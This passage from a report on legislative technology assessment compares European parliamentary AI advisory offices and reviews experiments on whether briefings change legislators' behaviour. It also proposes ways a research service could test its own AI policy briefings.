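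A small office is also easy to close. Putting the work inside a big agency gives it some protection but exposes it to fights over everything else the agency does. In 2025, House Republicans tried and failed to cut GAO's funding nearly in half and stop it from suing over money that the president had refused to spend, according to ArcaMax. GAO's head at the time warned that the draft budget would force the agency to "stop all technical assistance", according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, an article from the Center for Study of Responsive Law that argues for bringing back OTA. Congress could therefore have lost much of its advice on AI because of a dispute about presidential spending.

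The case for a new office is therefore fairly weak if it would only write more reports, but stronger if it would answer questions from members whom GAO doesn't reach and help committees understand the answers. The argument about duplication mostly doesn't apply in a country with no equivalent of GAO's science team, where the choice is among European designs that cost much less than OTA did.

### Three European designs

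| | Germany | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), since 1990 | Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), since 1989 | Parliamentary Office for Scientific and Technological Assessment (OPECST), since 1983 |
| Who does the work | Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, under contract | Parliament's own staff, helped by doctoral students | 18 deputies and 18 senators, helped by staff |
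| Who picks the subjects | A Bundestag committee, normally with the agreement of all parties | A board of MPs, peers, outside scientists and officials | Parliament's governing bodies, its committees, party leaders or groups of members |
| Usual product | Long report with options | Four-page note without recommendations | Report with recommendations |
| Examples of work on AI | Study of language models, April 2023 | Explainer, December 2023, and note on policy, January 2024 | Reports in March 2017 and November 2024 |

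Germany's parliament signs a contract with a research institute for five years at a time. The institute hires the researchers, so politicians can't place their aides in the office as OTA's board did. If the Bundestag is unhappy with the work, it can choose another institute when the contract ends. The drawback is that researchers employed by a university see less of the members of parliament and may not know what a committee is about to decide.

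Even so, TAB responded quickly to ChatGPT. The Bundestag commissioned a study of language models in early 2023, and TAB published it that April. According to Riousset and colleagues, the study explained how the models work, how people might use them in education and research, and what their limits and risks were. It was a background paper rather than one of TAB's full assessments, but it reached members while most of them were still learning what a language model was.

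The British office, POST, works inside Parliament and serves both Houses. A doctoral student on a three-month placement often drafts a note, and outside experts review it before publication. POST's explainer on AI defines the main terms, and its policy note covers the debate about regulation. A busy member has time to read a four-page note before a debate, but a note of that length can't explain how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

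POST also had a more cautious start than OTA. Charities funded it at first, then Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001. A legislature that is unsure whether it needs such an office could also start with a trial, though it should pay for the trial itself to avoid the questions about outside funding that come up with sponsored fellows.

France's technology assessment office is made up of legislators, who hear experts, write the reports and vote on whether to publish them. A council of scientists advises them. The 2024 report on AI had three authors: a deputy from the far-right National Rally, a senator from the conservative Republicans and a senator from the Socialists. They agreed on 18 proposals, some for the AI summit that France hosted the following February. Parliamentary staff would have struggled to make such proposals without seeming to take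 sides.

This design partly solves OTA's problem with demand, because the people who write the report can also propose amendments based on it. But members have little time and may know no more about AI than their colleagues. The 2024 report came out two years after ChatGPT's release and after the EU had adopted its AI Act. The office does deserve credit for studying AI in 2017, well before most legislatures took an interest.

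The dates show that a contract with an outside institute needn't be slow, and that having politicians in charge doesn't guarantee good timing. They don't allow a fair comparison of the designs' speed, though, because a four-page note and a long report are different tasks.

### The network that links the offices

The three offices belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which in 2024 had 14 full members and 11 associate members, including GAO. EPTA's members share research on technology and take turns holding its presidency for a year. Parliaments use ECPRD to send one another requests for comparative information.

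The Norwegian Board of Technology held EPTA's presidency in 2024 and chose AI as the subject of a joint report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024). Nineteen members each wrote about the same three subjects: AI in political campaigns and public debate, AI in parliaments and public services, and democratic control of AI. The Norwegian editors then compared the countries and presented the results in Oslo that October to representatives of 27 parliaments.

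They reported that nobody had yet observed systematic use of AI to influence an election, although there had been attempts in Denmark and France. They warned against concluding that the fears were exaggerated, because AI-made content also spreads in private chats, where researchers can't easily measure it. They also warned that exaggerating the threat of disinformation could make people distrust accurate news. A legislator deciding whether to ban political deepfakes would need to hear both warnings. The finding is two years old and needs checking against later elections.

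EPTA also lists its members' studies in a shared database. EPTA's *Science and Technology* (2025), the entry for GAO's account of its own work, gives a summary, the date and the team responsible. A parliament without its own office can search the database for AI studies and ask the researchers what has changed since. It would get most of the explanation of the technology for free and would have to pay only for analysis of its own laws.

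### Choices for a new office

The last column gives a reasonable starting point for a small office that has to advise on AI.

| Choice | What offices have done | What can go wrong | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda? | Committee chairs and the board at OTA; a committee with all parties in Germany; committees and the agency itself at GAO | A few insiders become the only users, or requests swamp the staff | Let any member ask a short question, and have a board with equal numbers from government and opposition choose the long studies |
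| Speed or depth? | 18 months or more at OTA; three months for GAO's two-page explainers; four-page notes at POST | A long report misses the vote, or a short note leaves out the hard part | Publish a short note within weeks, and start a long study only for a decision at least a year away |
| Options or recommendations? | Options at OTA and GAO; recommendations in France | Recommendations cost the office the trust of the losing side, and a list of options can leave out a good one | Have staff write the options, let critics suggest missing ones, and leave recommendations to members |
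| Staff or contractors? | Both at OTA; a contracted institute in Germany; experts on leave under H.R. 10946 | Permanent staff fall behind the technology, and visitors take their knowledge with them or favour their employers | Employ a small permanent team, add outside specialists for each study, and publish who pays them |

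## Testing whether advice reaches and changes legislators

A research office can publish sound reports that few members use, as probably happened to the Office of Technology Assessment. Counting downloads or requests doesn't show whether advice changes what members do, because members who ask for a briefing already care about the subject and might have acted the same way without it. Similarly, ControlAI's sign-up rate can't show how many politicians its briefings persuaded, because there is no comparison group.

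Researchers get around this by randomly choosing which legislators receive information and which receive it later or not at all. If the two groups then behave differently, and are large enough to rule out chance, the information is probably the reason.

### Emails about AI policy

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment of this kind on AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, the researchers and an AI think tank emailed the offices of about 7,300 US state legislators. Each office got one of six messages, all with an invitation to a webinar. Some messages also offered expert information with a fact sheet. Others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Besides the invitation, the control messages only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Half the messages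 stressed economic and international competition, and the other half stressed ethics and social effects.

The study counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to more material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small for the researchers to call either approach better. The ethical and economic messages did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held for both parties.

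The abstract gives only relative increases. A rise of 28% could mean that engagement went from 2% of offices to 2.6%, or from 20% to 25.6%. A research service deciding whether such emails are worth the effort would want the absolute figures.

Legislatures with long sessions and plenty of staff engaged more with the emails, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The first result is a concern because it means that emails work worst in the legislatures with the fewest other sources of advice. But these characteristics were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the states might explain either result.

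Schiff and Schiff call the stories "at least as persuasive as expert information", but the experiment measured interest rather than persuasion. An aide may have clicked without telling the legislator, or a legislator may have clicked, read the fact sheet and disagreed with it. Even a legislator who changed their mind might have had no AI bill to vote on. The control emails also linked to an organisation's home page, so part of the increase may only show that people would rather open a story.

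The result is still useful for writing briefings. A briefing that opens with a real case seems to get as much attention as one that opens with facts, and possibly more. A non-partisan service should then say how common such cases are, because a member can't judge the error rate from one wrongful arrest.

### Fifteen minutes on four bills

The political scientist Adam Zelizer took an unpaid internship with a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs to find out whether information changes what legislators do. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes how he briefed members of the 99-seat lower house of an unnamed state. He prepared reports on 16 real bills, randomly chose four for each of 76 legislators, and met 74 of the legislators in person. Members got about a page of research and 15 minutes of discussion, according to *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022),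 the Niskanen Center's interview with Zelizer.

The outcome was *cosponsorship*, in which a legislator publicly adds their name to a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 8.1% of the bills they were not briefed on and 13.5% of those they were briefed on. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, Zelizer puts the effect at 5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 8.4. That is one extra cosponsor for every 20 bill briefings. Each meeting covered four bills, so it took about five meetings to gain one cosponsor, which is little effort compared with most advice.

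One bill contained a serious drafting error, which the briefing pointed out. Briefed legislators were 16 points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. The sponsor later corrected the error and the bill passed. This may be the study's most encouraging result for a research service, because it suggests that members respond to a briefing's content and don't just become more supportive of any bill that someone explains to them. But the result comes from a single bill that Zelizer singled out afterwards, and he warns against making too much of it.

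The briefings mainly influenced legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills and had little effect on those who rarely did. If the same happened with a bill on frontier models, a fair briefing could widen the gap between the two sides and leave each member better able to vote the way they already leaned.

### Does a briefing spread?

Most of the legislators shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, usually friends from the same party. Zelizer repeated the experiment a year later with 81 legislators and 16 bills, then combined the two years to test whether briefing a legislator also affected their suitemates. A briefing raised the briefed legislator's cosponsorship by 4.5 points and an unbriefed suitemate's by 3.5, or 79% as much.

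*When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) reports that members got the research between weeks five and eight of a session of about 14 weeks. The effect on them appeared around weeks eight and nine, while the effect on their colleagues took until week 10 or even 12. The effect on colleagues also appeared only for bills that reached the floor, which fits the idea that legislators ask a friend only when they have to vote.

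The 79% figure is much less certain than it sounds. In the 2022 interview, Zelizer put it at about 60%. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (2018) gives separate results for each year. The estimated effect on colleagues was zero in the first year and 6.4 points in the second, when it was larger than the effect on the people who had attended the meeting. The second experiment was better designed to detect spread, but it is hard to believe that a second-hand briefing works better than the original. Some spread is likely, but its size is too uncertain to plan around a particular percentage.

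Members of Congress also appear to follow informed colleagues. Christian Fong, the other guest in the Niskanen Center interview, studied members who joined a committee partway through a term. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session. A research service with time for only a few meetings on AI should therefore start with the members whom others consult.

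### The same facts from a lobbyist

In the second year, an outside advocate for veterans briefed some of the legislators, using the same information as the staffer. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report in *The Limits of Lobbying* that the staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 points and the advocate's had no detectable effect. They conclude that non-partisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates.

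That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. It compared one staffer with one advocate, so the difference could come from their personalities as easily as from their jobs. In Zelizer's own analysis of the second year, the staffer's effect was 4.4 points (standard error 3.7) and the advocate's was 0.7 (standard error 3.6), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments in a north-eastern state with a full-time legislature. A college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent research on education funding to about 200 legislators at a time, hoping they would support it on Twitter. The research made no detectable difference. In the last experiment, no legislator in either group posted the requested message, so the test could hardly have detected an effect on anyone's opinion. The emails and letters also concerned bills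 that were nearly finished, and lobbyists may have far more influence earlier, during drafting.

These results only partly apply to AI. Veterans' bills appeal to both parties, and none of the 579 lobbyists registered in Zelizer's state represented veterans, so a one-page report had little competition. In Washington, thousands of lobbyists work on AI, and a member may have heard from several of them before the research service gets a meeting. Zelizer's legislature was also part-time and had few staff. But many questions about AI are new and technical, and a member with no settled view on incident reporting has more to learn from a 15-minute meeting than one who has argued about taxes for 20 years.

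### How much officials say they know

Before testing a briefing, it helps to know how prepared members already feel. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, cities and townships, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Across both surveys, 52% said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years.

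Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, as ChatGPT became famous. Many officials had evidently formed a view on regulation without feeling well informed about AI. That can be reasonable, since people can want rules for medicines without knowing any chemistry.

The surveys are now out of date, and they left out state and federal legislators. They also measured how informed people felt, but an official who has read one confidently written article may feel well informed and still be wrong.

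Recent figures for legislators are scarce. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, was published in January 2026, but its survey of state legislators' views on AI dates from late 2021 and early 2022. Of the 7,355 legislators they emailed, 129 took part, or about 2%. The sample resembled state legislators as a whole fairly well, with slightly too many Republicans, but people who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than those who don't. COSAC's survey of early 2026 covered how parliaments use AI, not what their members know about it.

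### A trial that a research service could run

A service can test its own briefings without denying anyone advice, by drawing lots for the order in which members get them. The steps might be:

1. Pick a briefing that no member needs for a vote in the next month. Get the agreement of every party's leaders and tell members that the service is testing its work.
2. Sort the offices by party, and by whether the member sits on the relevant committee. Within each set, draw lots for who gets the briefing in week one and who gets it in week four. Members who share staff or an office go into the same group.
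3. In week three, ask everyone the same few questions.
4. In week four, brief the rest.
5. Compare the two groups as the lots made them, including members who never opened the briefing. Comparing only those who read it would bring back the keen members' head start.

The service should give the briefing at once to anyone who asks for it early, but still count them in their original group. It should send corrections to everyone immediately. It should never publish an individual's answers, because an opponent could use them in a campaign. Zelizer had the approval of the chamber's leaders but didn't tell members that he would study their cosponsorships. A research service should be more open with members, because it depends on their trust for decades.

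Votes and cosponsorships are a poor measure of success for a non-partisan service. A good briefing on testing frontier models might persuade three members to support the amendment and three to oppose it, and the average effect would be zero. What the service can fairly aim to change is whether members know the facts. Here is an invented test of four questions, each with "don't know" as an option:

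| Question | Answer on 5 December 2026 | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Does the EU's AI Act require companies to evaluate their riskiest general-purpose models? | Yes | The member has confused the Act with the voluntary code |
| Does the Act itself say that this must happen before release? | No | The member thinks the code's promises are law |
| Has Congress overridden California's law on frontier models? | No | The member has taken a bill or an executive order for a statute |
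| If a forecaster's median date for full automation is 2040, does the forecaster think it will happen that year? | No, it is as likely to come later as sooner | The member reads a forecast as a schedule |

Staff should count confident wrong answers separately from "don't know", because a member who moves from the first to the second has learned something and is less likely to mislead the chamber. The service could also ask about fairness, for example whether the member would give the briefing to a colleague who disagrees with them. If answers to the fairness question differ sharply by party, the briefing has a legitimacy problem even if every member passes the test.

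Members may refuse to take a test. Asking them to spend two minutes on it at the end of a meeting that was already scheduled will probably get more answers than emailing it. Aides can take the test too, since they often do the reading.

### How many members it takes

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of members needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

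where p<sub>1</sub> is the share expected to say yes without the briefing and p<sub>2</sub> the share with it. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the briefing does nothing.

If the briefing has about the effect that Zelizer found and raises cosponsorship of one bill from 8% to 13%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0025, or about 586 members in each group. The total, nearly 1,200, is more than twice the membership of the US Congress.

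| What the trial measures | Change it should detect | Members needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Cosponsorship of one bill | From 8% to 13% | About 1,170 |
| Cosponsorship of 12 bills, with each member briefed on six | From 8% to 13% | About 100 |
| Correct answers to one question | From 40% to 60% | About 190 |
| Correct answers to one question | From 40% to 50% | About 770 |

The second row uses Zelizer's method, which counts each member once for every bill, so 100 members and 12 bills give 1,200 observations, and each member serves as their own comparison. This works only if a briefing on one bill doesn't change what the member thinks of the others. That may be true of 12 bills about veterans, but it would not be true of 12 amendments to the same AI bill. A service could spread the briefings over a session and choose separate subjects, such as deepfakes, hiring software and data centres.

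The figures for the knowledge test are numbers of answers, so a trial that needs 190 answers has to include about 320 members if 60% respond. Even if everyone answered, a trial in a chamber of 100 could detect only a large improvement, from 40% to about 67%. Small parliaments could run the same trial on the same briefing and combine the results, perhaps through ECPRD or EPTA.

A trial with too few participants does some harm, because people tend to take "no significant difference" to mean "the briefing doesn't work". A service that can't recruit enough participants would do better to use the test to find and rewrite the paragraphs that confused readers.

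### Following one briefing to an amendment

Tracing means following a particular piece of advice to find out what happened to it. It suits a small parliament and a single important bill, where a trial would not work. The advisory service records what it told each member and when, then looks for the same points in speeches, questions and amendments, and asks the member's aide where they came from.

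The best evidence that advice influenced a legislator is a change in a draft. Suppose a member reads in the December note that the EU requires tests but that the Act itself sets no date for finishing them. The member's January amendment then includes the words "before release", which weren't in the November draft. If the member's aide also says that the note prompted the change, and no campaign group had suggested the same words, the service has a fairly strong case that its advice made the difference. A speech that quotes the briefing is weaker evidence, because members often look for a quotation after they have made up their minds.

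Rutgers (2024) announced a larger version, in which researchers would send AI policy briefs to scientifically trained state legislators and track what they did. The tracking could show which legislators become active on AI. But these legislators might take up AI bills anyway, so without a comparison group that gets the briefs later, the researchers would struggle to tell how much the briefs affected what they did.

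Tracing also tends to make the service look more effective than it is, because staff remember the briefing that led to an amendment and forget the twenty that had no effect. A simple remedy is to pick ten briefings at random each year and trace all of them. Staff should also ask about amendments that members dropped, because persuading a member to withdraw an unworkable clause is a success that the official record may not show.
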